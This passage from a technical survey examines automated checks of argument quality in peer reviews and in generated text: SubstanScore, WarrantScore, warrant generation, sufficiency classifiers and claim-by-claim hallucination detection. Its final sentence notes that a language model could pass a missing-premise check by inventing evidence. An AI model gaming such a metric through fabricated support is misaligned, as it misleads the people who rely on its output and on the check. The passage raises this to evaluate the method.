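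One review criticises a paper on splitting Chinese text into words for not comparing its method sufficiently with others. The reviewer supports this criticism by explaining that the baseline was designed for different tasks. The reviewer also calls the general approach "interesting and promising" but doesn't say why, so that claim is unsupported.

Under the guidelines, evidence need not be correct, so a reviewer who misreads a paper can still have evidence for every claim. Purely factual statements do not count as claims, although Park and Cardie would require evidence for many of them. The check on peer reviews therefore covers only opinions without a stated reason.

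Guo and colleagues needed two rounds of annotation. In a pilot, fourteen annotators with two hours of training labelled reviews from another collection. Their agreement was only 0.367, measured with a version of alpha designed for stretches of text. Three of the researchers then refined the guidelines and labelled SubstanReview themselves. Their agreement was 0.657 on the 55 reviews that all three labelled, and they divided the other 495 among themselves.

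The researchers blame the low pilot score on the large number of annotators and their lack of expertise. But the reviews and the guidelines also changed between the two rounds, and the three experts had helped write the guidelines. The pilot may better indicate how well a conference's own volunteers would agree after a short training session.

Most of the disagreement was about whether a passage was a claim or evidence for one. The reviewer of the Chinese paper also calls one of its descriptions "misleading". The annotators treated this as part of the evidence for the criticism about comparisons, but someone could reasonably treat it as a separate criticism, which would need its own evidence.

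Such decisions can change the results considerably. In the pilot, 61% of the praise had evidence, compared with 27% to 35% at every venue in SubstanReview. The choice of reviews may explain part of the difference, but the guidelines and the annotators probably contributed too.

### Scoring a review

To summarise a whole review in one number, Guo and colleagues defined

SubstanScore = (claims with evidence / all claims) × number of words in the review

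A 500-word review with six claims, three of which have evidence, scores 0.5 × 500 = 250. If a review makes no claims, the researchers set the fraction of claims with evidence to 1. They multiply this fraction by length because a very short review could otherwise get a perfect score while giving the authors almost no information.

The annotators also rated how well each review substantiated its claims, on a three-point scale. SubstanScore had a rank correlation of 0.76 with these ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the reviews in the same order. Guo and colleagues report that neither part of the formula correlated as strongly on its own. But Mori, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) later found in *WarrantScore* that length alone did better than SubstanScore on 50 of the reviews.

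The ratings are also less independent of the score than they should be, because the people who rated the reviews had just marked the claims and evidence in them. Since the score used these human labels, the correlation doesn't show how well an automatic version would work.

### Did reviewers stop giving evidence?

Guo and colleagues report a "concerning decrease" in substantiation, from 52% of claims in 2016 to 45% in 2022. They connect it with complaints that peer review is getting worse. The percentages below are averages over the reviews from each venue:

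| Venue | Reviews | All claims with evidence | Praise with evidence | Criticism with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2016 | 19 | 51.8% | 28.0% | 87.0% |
| ACL 2017 | 134 | 47.7% | 26.7% | 78.6% |
| COLING 2020 | 56 | 45.4% | 35.0% | 74.7% |
| ACL Rolling Review 2022 | 341 | 44.7% | 30.4% | 75.5% |

More than half of the decline comes from the first venue, which has only 19 reviews with about four claims each. If each claim independently had a 50% chance of having evidence, the share of claims with evidence would vary between four-claim reviews with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The average of 19 reviews would then have a standard error of about 6 points, which is nearly as large as the whole 7-point decline.

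Without the first venue, the decline is 3 points, but the last venue included only papers that conferences later accepted. Reviewers probably praise such papers more, and they seldom give evidence for praise. Praise made up 55% of the claims in the 2022 reviews, compared with 47% at ACL 2017.

This difference could explain the remaining decline. Weighting the table's figures for praise and criticism by the number of claims gives 54.0% of claims with evidence for ACL 2017 and 50.8% for 2022. These figures are higher than those in the table because they pool the claims instead of averaging over reviews. If the 2022 reviews had the same mix of praise and criticism as the ACL 2017 reviews, their figure would be 54.1%, and the decline would disappear.

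Consent may also bias the dataset, which includes only reviews that both the reviewer and the paper's authors agreed to share. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that confident reviewers are more likely to agree. The data therefore provide little evidence that reviewers supported their claims less over time.

### Finding evidence as in question answering

To automate the check, Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa to tag the claims word by word, with separate B and I tags for praise and criticism.

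For the second step, they adapted a method from question answering, where a program receives a question and an article and marks the passage that contains the answer. Here the claim takes the place of the question and the review takes the place of the article. For each claim, the program works as follows:

1. It puts the claim and the review together in one sequence, with a special marker at the beginning.
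2. A BERT-type model called SpanBERT scores every position as a possible start of the evidence and as a possible end.
3. The program returns the passage between the best start and the best end.
4. If the best answer is the marker at the beginning, the program treats it as an empty answer and reports that the claim has no evidence.

The program can return only one continuous passage, even if the reviewer's evidence is in two places. This matters little for the missing-premise check, because finding either passage shows that the claim has evidence.

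With claims that people had already marked, SpanBERT found exactly the right passage 64% of the time, and its F1 for overlapping words was 0.82. The results were much worse when it had to rely on RoBERTa's claims. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system, counted word by word:

| | Praise | Criticism | Evidence for praise | Evidence for criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 79% | 81% | 25% | 75% |
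| Recall | 54% | 67% | 57% | 33% |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

When the system marked words as evidence for a criticism, it was right 75% of the time, but it found only 33% of the words that annotators had marked. For praise, it found 57% of the annotators' words, but three quarters of the words it marked were wrong. The system therefore tends to make criticism look less supported than it is, and praise more supported. A conference that used it to find unfounded criticism would wrongly accuse many reviewers who had given reasons.

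Guo and colleagues' published scores count words, not claims, so the figure of 33% does not mean that the system found no evidence for two thirds of the supported criticisms. If the system found half of the words in a passage of evidence, its recall for that passage would be only 50%, but it would correctly report that the claim had evidence. The scores therefore do not show how many of the system's warnings would be right.

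### Why missed links cause false alarms

In the example in the first section, the program's only error was missing premises, and it raised many false alarms. A real program also wrongly detects support for some claims. Suppose a document contains 100 claims, 70 supported and 30 unsupported. A program finds all the claims, but it misses the support for 30% of the supported claims and wrongly detects support for 20% of the unsupported ones. It will flag 21 supported claims by mistake and 24 unsupported claims correctly, so only 53% of its 45 flags are right.

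In general, if S claims have support and U do not, the share of flags that are right is

U(1 − i) / [U(1 − i) + S × m]

where m is the share of supported claims whose support the program misses, and i is the share of unsupported claims for which it invents support. With the same error rates, the result depends on how well the writer has supported the claims:

| Claims with support | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
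|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 15 | 40 | 73% |
| 70 of 100 | 21 | 24 | 53% |
| 90 of 100 | 27 | 8 | 23% |

Warnings are therefore least reliable for careful writers. Suppose a text had 70 supported claims and the program still invented support for 20% of the unsupported ones. For four out of five flags to be right, the program could miss the support for at most 6 of the 70, an error rate of 9% instead of 30%.

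If the program accepted links more readily, it would raise fewer false flags, but it would also find more support that isn't there and miss more unsupported claims. A real program also fails to detect some claims, so it can never flag them. Guo and colleagues describe their system as a research prototype and warn against using it for practical evaluations, especially where decisions depend on the result.

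### Later systems

Mori and colleagues trained ModernBERT on SubstanReview. This newer BERT-type model can read a whole review at once, while the earlier models had to split long reviews into pieces. The improvement was small. F1 for finding claims rose from 0.556 to 0.569, even though the new model did not have to separate praise from criticism. For finding evidence, exact matches rose from 64% to 67%, but F1 for overlapping words fell from 0.82 to 0.72. The two studies also tested on different divisions of the data, so small differences between their results mean little.

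They then applied the model to reviews from other venues. In 509 reviews, the share of claims with evidence correlated at only 0.10 with human ratings of how unbiased and evidence-based the reviews were. In reviews from a 2019 machine learning conference, the share was 44% in those a language model had classified as sufficient and 46% in those it had classified as deficient.

These tests do not isolate the cause. The model may have found the wrong claims and evidence, or the share of claims with evidence may be a poor measure of a review's quality. The sorting also reflected other qualities, such as the reviewer's expertise. Still, the results give a conference little reason to rank reviews by the share of claims that this model finds evidence for.

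Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, used a scale instead of a yes-or-no question. Three annotators decided whether each of 1,430 review comments contained a claim and, if so, rated from 1 to 5 how well the reviewer justified it. They agreed moderately on the ratings (weighted κ of 0.495). Deciding whether a comment contained a claim was harder, with an average F1 of only 0.19 between pairs of annotators, which the researchers attribute mainly to one annotator who labelled differently from the others. A missing-premise check depends on that decision, because a program looks for evidence only after it has identified a claim.

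Language models can be used instead of training a system on labelled reviews. Guo and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a single review in May 2023. Without the annotation guidelines, it gave a claim as evidence for that same claim. When given the guidelines, it found the criticisms but attached evidence from one criticism to another. One review is too few to judge the method, and the models have improved a great deal since.

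*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to analyse 4,244 reviews of accepted papers from two machine learning conferences, ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The prompt included ten examples from SubstanReview. The model identified the criticisms in each review, merged those about the same aspect of the paper, and labelled each one according to whether the reviewer had substantiated it. On average, it labelled 87% of the criticisms in an ICLR review and 88% in a NeurIPS review as substantiated, and the difference was not statistically significant.

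These shares are higher than the 75% to 79% that annotators found in the larger SubstanReview collections, but the rules for what counted as a criticism and what needed evidence were different. Rao and colleagues also counted requests and suggestions as criticisms, and generally treated them as needing no further evidence. For example, a reviewer who asks for a comparison with a more recent method doesn't have to justify the request, but one who says the derivations are hard to follow should say where.

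Rao and colleagues excluded praise because the evidence for a statement such as "the paper is well-written" is in the paper itself. Excluding praise from SubstanReview would remove more than three quarters of the claims without evidence, going by the averages for 2022. If a program flagged every claim without evidence instead, reviewers would mostly have to justify their praise. But a reviewer who calls a paper's experiments "extensive and complete" may not have read them closely, and an editor who relies on that judgment could accept a weak paper.

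## Can a program judge whether the stated evidence justifies the claim?

A check for missing premises would accept "The bridge is no longer safe because the paint is peeling on two piers", since the claim has a reason. But the reason is bad because it relies on the unstated assumption, or warrant, that peeling paint makes a bridge dangerous. If the writer had cited cracks instead of paint, the argument would have the same structure but a different warrant. To tell these arguments apart, a program has to judge the step from the premise to the claim. Researchers first tried to train programs to do this with labelled examples, and later tried to write out the warrant and test it.

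### Learning from human judgments

Stab and Gurevych (2017), in *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, reused the 402 student essays and took their standard from the logicians Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair. By this standard, the premises of a logically good argument must be relevant to the claim, acceptable as facts or common knowledge, and *sufficient*, meaning that together they provide enough evidence to accept or reject the claim.

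One essay claims that tourism harms natural habitats in the countries tourists visit, and its only evidence is the damage to Australia's Great Barrier Reef. That evidence is insufficient because one case can't establish a general claim. Another essay argues that cloning will benefit people who need organ transplants, because cloned organs would match the patient's tissue and shorten healing. This evidence is sufficient even if the premises are false, because their truth is judged separately, under the criterion of acceptability.

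Three annotators judged whether 433 arguments gave sufficient evidence for their claims, and they agreed on 91% of them (κ = 0.77). Sufficiency was the only one of the three criteria that people could apply reliably. In trials on 100 arguments, κ was 0.44 for relevance and 0.26 for acceptability. Disagreements about sufficiency often came from how strong the claim was. The claim "Watching television too often can have a negative effect" needs only one good example because it says "can", but annotators tended to overlook the word.

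The full collection has 1,029 arguments, one per body paragraph, and 34% of them are insufficient. Stab and Gurevych trained a small neural network to recognise the insufficient ones from the words of the paragraph. It was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% for annotators scored against each other and 66.2% for a program that labels every argument sufficient. About a quarter of the arguments it flagged were sufficient.

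The words that best separated sufficient from insufficient arguments included "example", "instance", "my" and "friend". Students who argue from a single example or from personal experience often have too little evidence, so these words are useful but imperfect clues. The network misclassified 41 sufficient arguments in every round of testing, and 35 of these contained an example, usually alongside other premises that were enough to support the claim.

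Gurcke, Alshomary and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation*, raised the macro F1 on the same essays from 0.83 to 0.88, about the same as for human annotators, by using RoBERTa. They then tested what the model was relying on by changing its input:

| Input to RoBERTa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole paragraph | 0.876 |
| Paragraph with the claim hidden | 0.875 |
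| Claim alone | 0.553 |
| Paragraph with the claim marked | 0.885 |
| Paragraph with a machine-written claim in place of the original | 0.878 |

The model did just as well without the claim, so it can't have been judging whether the premises justify that particular claim. Gurcke and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise good premises, which tend to come from students who also draw reasonable conclusions. The exact claim may also make little difference in these essays. If nearly all the claims are general, a paragraph with only one anecdote will be insufficient whichever claim it supports. A better test would pair the same premises with a stronger and a weaker claim, such as "tourism harms habitats" and "tourism can harm habitats". A model that doesn't use the claim would give both versions the same label.

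The machine-written claims came from an attempt to measure sufficiency more directly. If the premises are sufficient, a language model given only the premises should generate something close to the writer's claim. This approach did not improve the classification, partly because the same premises can justify several claims. However, the researchers judged that in 29 of 50 insufficient arguments, the premises supported the claim that the model had generated. One student described feeling better after playing the guitar and concluded that everyone should develop a hobby. The model generated the narrower claim that playing an instrument was very important to the writer. A suggestion to narrow the claim may help someone revising an essay more than the label "insufficient".

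Sufficiency is also harder to judge than Stab and Gurevych's κ of 0.77 suggests. Their annotators had trained together and only had to answer yes or no. When five people from different academic backgrounds rated the sufficiency of 100 of these arguments from 1 to 5, their agreement (alpha) was only 0.23. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) avoids absolute ratings by asking a model which of two arguments has premises more sufficient for its conclusion. Comparisons may be easier to make consistently, but the better of two arguments can still be insufficient.

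### Can a language model write the missing warrant?

A program that writes out the warrant gives people something specific to accept or reject. In *Harnessing Toulmin’s theory for zero-shot argument explication*, Gupta, Zuckerman and O’Connor (2024) gave GPT-4 an argument followed only by the words "According to Toulmin model," and it usually replied with a claim, grounds and a warrant. They then rewrote each reason GPT-4 had found as a separate argument ("The paint is peeling on two piers. Therefore, the bridge is no longer safe") and repeated the prompt to get a warrant for that step.

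Two freelancers with graduate-level expertise in English composition and rhetoric evaluated the warrants. For each of 150 pairs of a claim and a reason, they saw three warrants in random order. One was written by a person and came from an existing dataset, one came from GPT-4, and one came from Llama 2 (70 billion parameters). An acceptable warrant had to explain the link between the reason and the claim fully, do more than restate it as "if reason then claim", and be necessary for the claim to follow from the reason.

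The experts accepted 61.7% of GPT-4's warrants, 45.7% of the human ones and 26.3% of Llama 2's. The human warrants came from older datasets, and their writers were presumably not trying to meet these criteria, which makes GPT-4's lead over them less impressive. The experts also agreed little with each other (κ was 0.18 for the human warrants and 0.24 for GPT-4's), so another pair might have produced quite different percentages.

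Systems do better on cleaner arguments. Pirozelli and colleagues' system added unstated premises to textbook arguments, and two people gave those premises an average rating of 2.86 out of 3. But textbook authors choose arguments whose missing premises are fairly clear, unlike people writing news comments, which made up half of Gupta and colleagues' test.

An acceptable warrant does not have to be true, because the experts were supposed to accept a warrant that the argument needs even if they disagreed with it. For example, "Peeling paint is a sign that a bridge's piers are failing" is a good statement of what the writer must be assuming, but it is false. A program that only writes an acceptable warrant therefore explains the argument without assessing it.

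A model may also make a bad argument look better by inventing a more sensible warrant than the writer had in mind. To guard against this, the grading instructions in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) allow an added premise only if it states something clearly implicit in the original, and penalise one that repairs a fallacy or fills a gap the writer left open.

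### How WarrantScore works

Mori and colleagues added warrants to SubstanScore, which multiplies the share of a review's claims that have evidence by the review's length. In one of their examples, a reviewer recommends rejecting a paper because many studies have already examined its topic. SubstanScore counts this claim as supported, but the warrant would be that conferences should not accept papers on well-studied topics, and many researchers would dispute that.

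For each claim with evidence, the program works as follows:

1. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, writes a warrant that connects the evidence to the claim, based on the common sense that reviewers acquire through experience.
2. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters) accepts or rejects the warrant. If it rejects the warrant, gpt-oss writes another, and the program gives up after three rejections.
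3. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash rates the plausibility of an accepted warrant from 1 to 4.

The score for the whole review is

WarrantScore = [Σₙ V(wₙ) × sₙ / N] × number of words in the review

where N is the number of claims, sₙ is 1 if claim n has evidence and 0 if it does not, and V(wₙ) is the rating of its warrant divided by 4. If every warrant gets a 4, WarrantScore equals SubstanScore.

When the program finds no acceptable warrant after three attempts, it sets V to 1, the same value as for a perfectly plausible warrant. Mori and colleagues justify this with SubstanScore's assumption that any evidence supports its claim. But acceptable warrants are probably hardest to write for the worst arguments, so the default may favor arguments with the fault that the score is meant to detect.

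For example, a 500-word review might make six claims and give evidence for three, with two of the warrants rated 4 and 2. If the third warrant is acceptable but very implausible, with a rating of 1, the review scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/6 × 500 = 146. If the program can't find an acceptable warrant for that claim, it uses a default of 1 in place of the 0.25, and the review scores 208. A default of 0 would give 125 and would make more sense, although it would penalize reviewers whenever the program failed to find an acceptable warrant for a good argument.

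Mori and colleagues trained the model that accepts or rejects warrants on judgments collected by Gupta and colleagues, and report that it was right on 91.8% of the judgments held back for testing. That accuracy is surprisingly high, given that two experts barely agreed on the labels. The judgments also concerned news comments and short essays, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model judges warrants in peer reviews.

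### Do the warrants improve the score?

Mori and colleagues compared WarrantScore with human ratings on 50 reviews from SubstanReview, where people had marked the claims and evidence, and on 509 reviews from a second dataset, RottenReview, where a program had marked them. They also replaced the warrant ratings with random numbers from 1 to 4, repeated this 20,000 times and took the median result. The table shows rank correlations with the human ratings, using GPT-5 to rate the warrants:

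| Measure | SubstanReview | RottenReview |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims with evidence | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Same, weighted by warrant ratings | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Same, weighted by random ratings | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Same, weighted by similarity of claim and evidence | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| SubstanScore | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| WarrantScore | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| WarrantScore with random ratings | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Length of the review alone | 0.77 | 0.33 |

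On SubstanReview, WarrantScore reaches 0.82, compared with 0.70 for SubstanScore. Most of this improvement doesn't depend on whether the warrants are plausible, because WarrantScore reaches 0.79 even with random ratings. With Gemini as the rater, it reaches 0.80, only 0.01 higher than with random ratings.

It is strange that random ratings help on SubstanReview, because multiplying the claims by random numbers should add noise and lower the correlation, as it does on RottenReview. Mori and colleagues don't explain the result. The two scores may differ in some other way on SubstanReview, such as in how they treat reviews without claims. The sample is also only 50 reviews, so a correlation of 0.82 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

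RottenReview provides better evidence that the ratings contain some information. Weighting the claims by warrant ratings raises the correlation from 0.10 to 0.18, while random weights give 0.09. But a much simpler method achieves the same improvement by measuring how similar the claim and its evidence are in meaning, without writing any warrant. Assessing the connection between claim and evidence may therefore help a little, but the experiment doesn't show that the benefit comes from writing out the warrant.

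Length alone predicts the ratings on RottenReview better than WarrantScore does. Longer reviews may be better substantiated, but people also seem to be biased towards length. Mori and colleagues cite an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues in which experts gave higher ratings to reviews padded with redundant text. A score that includes length as a factor will agree with biased ratings and be easy to inflate. When Mori and colleagues added a summary of each review to its end, the average WarrantScore rose from 105 to 175, although the reviewers had given no new evidence.

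Without the length factor, the average barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.27. Reviews that a language model had classified as sufficient also scored higher on this version than those it had classified as deficient (0.28 against 0.23), whereas the plain share of claims with evidence was not higher for them. Mori and colleagues conclude that only the warrant ratings provide a robust evaluation. But the similarity measure separated the two groups slightly better, and padding hardly affected it either. It failed their robustness test only because its tiny change was statistically significant at the 1% level, while the tiny change in the warrant-based score, with a p-value of 0.02, was not. The labels are also not independent of the method, since gpt-oss both classified the reviews and wrote the warrants.

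A model trained directly on the human ratings did better on RottenReview, with a correlation of 0.49 on the test reviews. But it scored the deficient reviews higher than the sufficient ones, and it doesn't identify any claims, evidence or warrants. WarrantScore shows which assumption it rated, so an editor can examine the assumption and disagree with the rating.

### Turning a weak step into a false premise

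*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adds whatever premises an argument in a peer review needs for its conclusion to follow by strict logic. The only remaining question is whether each premise is true. For the peeling paint, the premises might become "The paint is peeling on two piers" and "If the paint is peeling on a bridge's piers, the bridge is not safe." The first may be true, but the second is false, so the insufficient reason now appears as a false premise that a checker can identify.

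The program builds this version of a reviewer's criticism in several steps:

1. A language model reads the criticism and the paper, and lists the stated and unstated premises and the conclusion.
2. The model translates them into logical formulas, and a *SAT solver*, a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together, checks whether the premises imply the conclusion.
3. If they don't, or if the argument is circular, the model tries again.
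4. If they do, the model translates the formulas back into English and checks whether they still represent what the reviewer meant. If not, it starts again with an explanation of the problem, up to a limit of ten rounds.

With Claude Sonnet 3.7, every reconstruction passed the logic check, and people rated the reconstructions' faithfulness at 4.5 out of 5 on average. The added premises may fill gaps that the reviewer left, which the instructions in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* forbid. Filling them does less harm here because the program then checks whether the added premise is true.

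Strict logic is a demanding standard for ordinary arguments, though. Cracks in two piers are a good reason to think a bridge is unsafe, but they don't guarantee it. A strict checker would reject this reasonable argument because the premise "If a bridge has cracks in two piers, it is not safe" is not always true. Ryu and colleagues reduce the problem by rating truth from 1 to 5 and treating only 1 and 2 as false.

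Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours checking reviews of 40 machine learning papers, including 1,748 premises from 422 arguments. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses that reviewers listed were incorrect or rested on a false premise about the paper. SubstanScore cannot detect such errors.

Eight language models then tried to find the same errors. On criticisms with stated reasons, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.22 when it rated each criticism as a whole. Its F1 rose to 0.48 when it rated each premise and treated a criticism as misinformed if any premise was false. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved more, from 0.14 to 0.47.

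Part of this improvement may come from the scoring. A rule that needs only one false premise probably classifies more criticisms as misinformed, and a high F1 is easier to get on a more common category. But GPT-5's κ with the human ratings on the five-point scale also rose, from 0.18 to 0.35, so rating premises separately seems to help. The results leave out the cases where the first stage failed, because the annotators skipped the premises of any argument whose reconstruction they considered unfaithful.

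The models did worst on criticisms without a stated reason, where the highest F1 was 0.24. Many of these were value judgments, which even people find hard to call true or false. An F1 of 0.48 is too low for a conference to reject criticisms automatically. The models worked without the papers' figures and appendices, and stronger models have appeared since. When Claude Sonnet 4 also received the authors' replies to the reviews, its F1 on criticisms with reasons rose from 0.40 to 0.49.

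### Making a model state its warrant

A program can require a language model to state its warrant from the start, instead of reconstructing the argument afterwards. *ODYSSEY* (Mahadevan, 2026) proposes this for systems that collect claims from documents such as research papers and company filings. To enter the system's permanent store, a claim needs a "ticket" with five of Toulmin's roles: the claim, the grounds, the warrant, a qualifier that limits the claim's strength, and a rebuttal that describes when it would fail. The system then compares the ticket with the source material and accepts the claim, holds it for review or blocks it.

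Mahadevan tested the tickets on seven cases, including a claim about microplastics and one about pressure on a company's profit margins. All seven tickets were complete, but the system held every claim for review because each had an unresolved rebuttal. Mahadevan considers this the desired behaviour, since a complete ticket shows only that people can inspect the argument, not that the claim is true. But because every claim got the same result, the test can't show whether the system distinguishes good warrants from bad ones. If the system holds every claim that has a rebuttal, people will also have a lot to review, because almost any claim about the world has exceptions.

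In a second test, three language models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters wrote tickets for the same six claims. With each model, the system flagged only the claim about the dating of the dinosaurs' extinction. Mahadevan takes this as a sign that the flag depends on the source material, not the choice of model. That is probably right, but the material given to the models already included information about how well each claim matched its source. The flag also concerned whether the ticket preserved the original claim and matched the source, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model can recognise a bad warrant.

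Stating the warrant still makes it easier for people to judge an argument. A city official might accept that streets with protected bike lanes have fewer injuries but doubt that the lanes are the reason. GroundWork, the shared argument editor built by Vink and colleagues, lets users record such a doubt against the warrant alone. The language model's suggestions enter the working argument only after a person approves them. Four professionals from consulting, product development, law and immunology who tried the editor distinguished the role that evidence plays in an argument from how much weight it deserves. The weight depended on factors such as the source's authority and how recent it was, which Toulmin's six roles do not record.

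## Can argument mining tell whether generated text is hallucinated?

Argument mining cannot detect hallucinations by itself, because it analyses only the text and not the source. *Argumentation-Based Person-Tailored Storytelling for Older Adults* (2026) describes a system that labels claims and premises in stories written by a language model, and states that this labelling does not check facts or detect hallucinations.

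The usual way to detect hallucinations is to compare a text with a source, one claim at a time. Argument mining could also be used to choose which claims to compare and to examine the reasoning that connects them.

### How the usual check works

Checking claims one at a time became common with FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. As Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar explain in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), FActScore splits a text into small factual statements and calculates the share that an outside source such as Wikipedia supports. Many later systems instead check the statements against the documents that the model was supposed to rely on.

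Suppose that a language model received this inspection report: "The railings are unsafe because of rust. The piers are in good condition." It then wrote, "The city should replace the bridge because it is no longer safe: inspectors found cracks in two piers." The check has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that can be true or false on their own, such as "the bridge is no longer safe" and "inspectors found cracks in two piers".
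2. Search the source for passages that bear on each claim. For the cracks, this is the sentence about the piers.
3. Test whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The report contradicts the claim about cracks. It does neither for the claim about the bridge's safety, since it calls only the railings unsafe.
4. Combine the verdicts. Under a strict rule, the answer passes only if the source entails every claim.

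*HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which are claims that contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which go beyond it.

The entailment test still makes many errors. Bergeron and colleagues list the results of 18 models on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 sets of claims labelled by people. The best model, Qwen3-32B, had an average balanced accuracy of 77.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Its score ranged from 60% to 90% across the sets. Larger models did not always score higher, since a specialised model with 7 billion parameters scored 77.4% and a general one with 405 billion scored 74.4%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

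### Two versions of the check

*CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole procedure into a single prompt. The model splits the claim into parts. For each part, it copies the phrase in the source that confirms or contradicts it, or marks the part as neutral if there is no such phrase. It accepts the claim only if the source entails every part.

The researchers tested this on 500 machine-written claims from each of three collections, half of them supported by their source. In the baseline, they simply asked the model whether the claim was consistent with the document. The table shows the average accuracy of four models trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

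| Type of text | Simple question | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from search engines | 70.9% | 76.1% |
| Long answers to questions | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Summaries of interviews | 75.0% | 79.7% |

The average gain was 3.8 percentage points. Four ordinary models gained only 1.9 points on average, and all four did worse on the interview summaries.

HallDetect, the system that Oukelmoun and colleagues built, is designed to run on a single consumer graphics card. A language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters extracts up to ten claims from the answer, and a much smaller BERT-type model tests them for entailment. Evidence may be spread over a whole document or confined to one sentence, so the system divides the source in five ways, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks. It then compares each claim c with every chunk k and calculates

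score(c) = maxₖ P(entailment | k, c) − maxₖ P(contradiction | k, c)

The two maxima can come from different chunks. If the strongest support for the cracks has a probability of 0.05 and the strongest contradiction has a probability of 0.90, the score is −0.85. For the whole answer, the system combines the n scores:

hallucination score = 1 − [score(c₁) × … × score(cₙ)]^(1/n)

If any claim scores zero or less, the hallucination score is automatically 1. The system flags an answer at 0.5 or above.

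This rule handles contradictions well but can be erratic with invented details. Suppose nine of an answer's ten claims score 0.9, and the tenth is a detail that no passage supports or contradicts, so its score is close to zero. If that score is 0.01, the hallucination score is 0.43 and the answer passes, but at −0.01 the hallucination score is 1 and the system flags the answer.

On summaries of news articles, HallDetect's F1 was between 0.734 and 0.771, depending on which model extracted the claims. The same entailment model scored 0.638 when it compared the whole summary with the whole article. Checking single claims raised recall from 0.517 to at least 0.961 but lowered precision from 0.833 to at most 0.643. The system therefore found nearly every hallucinated summary, but more than a third of its flags were wrong. On summaries of dialogues, its best F1 was only 0.362, and nearly four out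 of five flags were wrong. HallDetect splits both the answer and the source, and Oukelmoun and colleagues point out that their experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

### What gets lost when a program splits the claims

Eliav and colleagues tested splitting separately by adding one part of their procedure at a time. Across eight models and 100 examples from each collection, accuracy averaged 74.1% with the simple question. Splitting the claims lowered it to 73.3%, distinguishing neutral from contradicted claims then raised it to 75.0%, and requiring the model to find evidence raised it to 76.4%. Two of the researchers also read two models' reasoning on a small sample and found that the models handled the evidence correctly for 97% to 98% of the parts with the full procedure, compared with 68% to 72% without it. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from looking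 for evidence.

Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, found that splitting claims before judging them made the results worse. They entered a competition to classify claims from an AI research assistant as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 0.49 when it judged whole claims and 0.44 when it split them first. It often rejected a claim because of one unsupported detail, while the annotators had accepted the claim because the source supported its general meaning. The test set was unusually hard, since it contained only claims on which an expert and a language model had disagreed, and similar claims sometimes had different labels. The winning entry, which combined three fine-tuned BERT-type models, scored 0.60.

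Splitting can also change what a claim means. HallDetect's prompt tells the language model to copy each claim exactly, which prevents it from correcting errors. But an exact copy of "it is no longer safe" does not show that "it" is the bridge. Oukelmoun and colleagues report that such pronouns are the main bottleneck in their system and lead to false contradictions. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) mainly targets this loss of context. Its method keeps the separate parts but rescores the evidence for them in light of the full claim.

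A source may support every part of a generated claim without supporting the whole claim. Eliav and colleagues describe a source about two women named Ann Jansson, one a footballer and the other a race walker who won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. If a model writes that the footballer won the medal, a checker can find support for "Ann Jansson is a footballer" and for "Ann Jansson won a medal". The researchers therefore instructed their models to check combinations of parts. In the outputs they read, no model detected such an error, though the sample may have contained none.

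Splitting a sentence into separate statements can also discard the relation expressed by "because". Suppose a report says, "The bridge is unsafe because its deck is worn through. The railings are also rusty." A model writes, "The bridge is unsafe because its railings are rusty." Both statements match the report, but the report gives a different reason. An argument mining program records the support link between statements, so a checker could compare both the statements and the link with the source. Neither Eliav and colleagues nor Oukelmoun and colleagues do this.

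### A stated reason is not evidence of truth

The missing-premise check and the source check can disagree in both directions. The table applies them to four texts about the bridge, using the original report, in which the railings are unsafe because of rust and the piers are in good condition:

| Generated text | Premise stated? | Source backs the claim? | Missing-premise check | Source check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
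| "The railings are unsafe because they are rusty" | Yes | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| "The bridge is no longer safe: inspectors found cracks in two piers" | Yes | No | Passes | Flags |
| "The piers are in good condition" | No | Yes | Flags | Passes |
| "The bridge is no longer safe" | No | No | Flags | Flags |

The text about cracks is a well-formed argument with a false premise. Cracked piers would be a good reason to call the bridge unsafe, so the text would probably also pass a check on whether its premise is sufficient. The last text makes the same claim without a reason, so a missing-premise check would flag it. A language model can pass that check by inventing evidence, so rewarding models for passing it might encourage hallucination.

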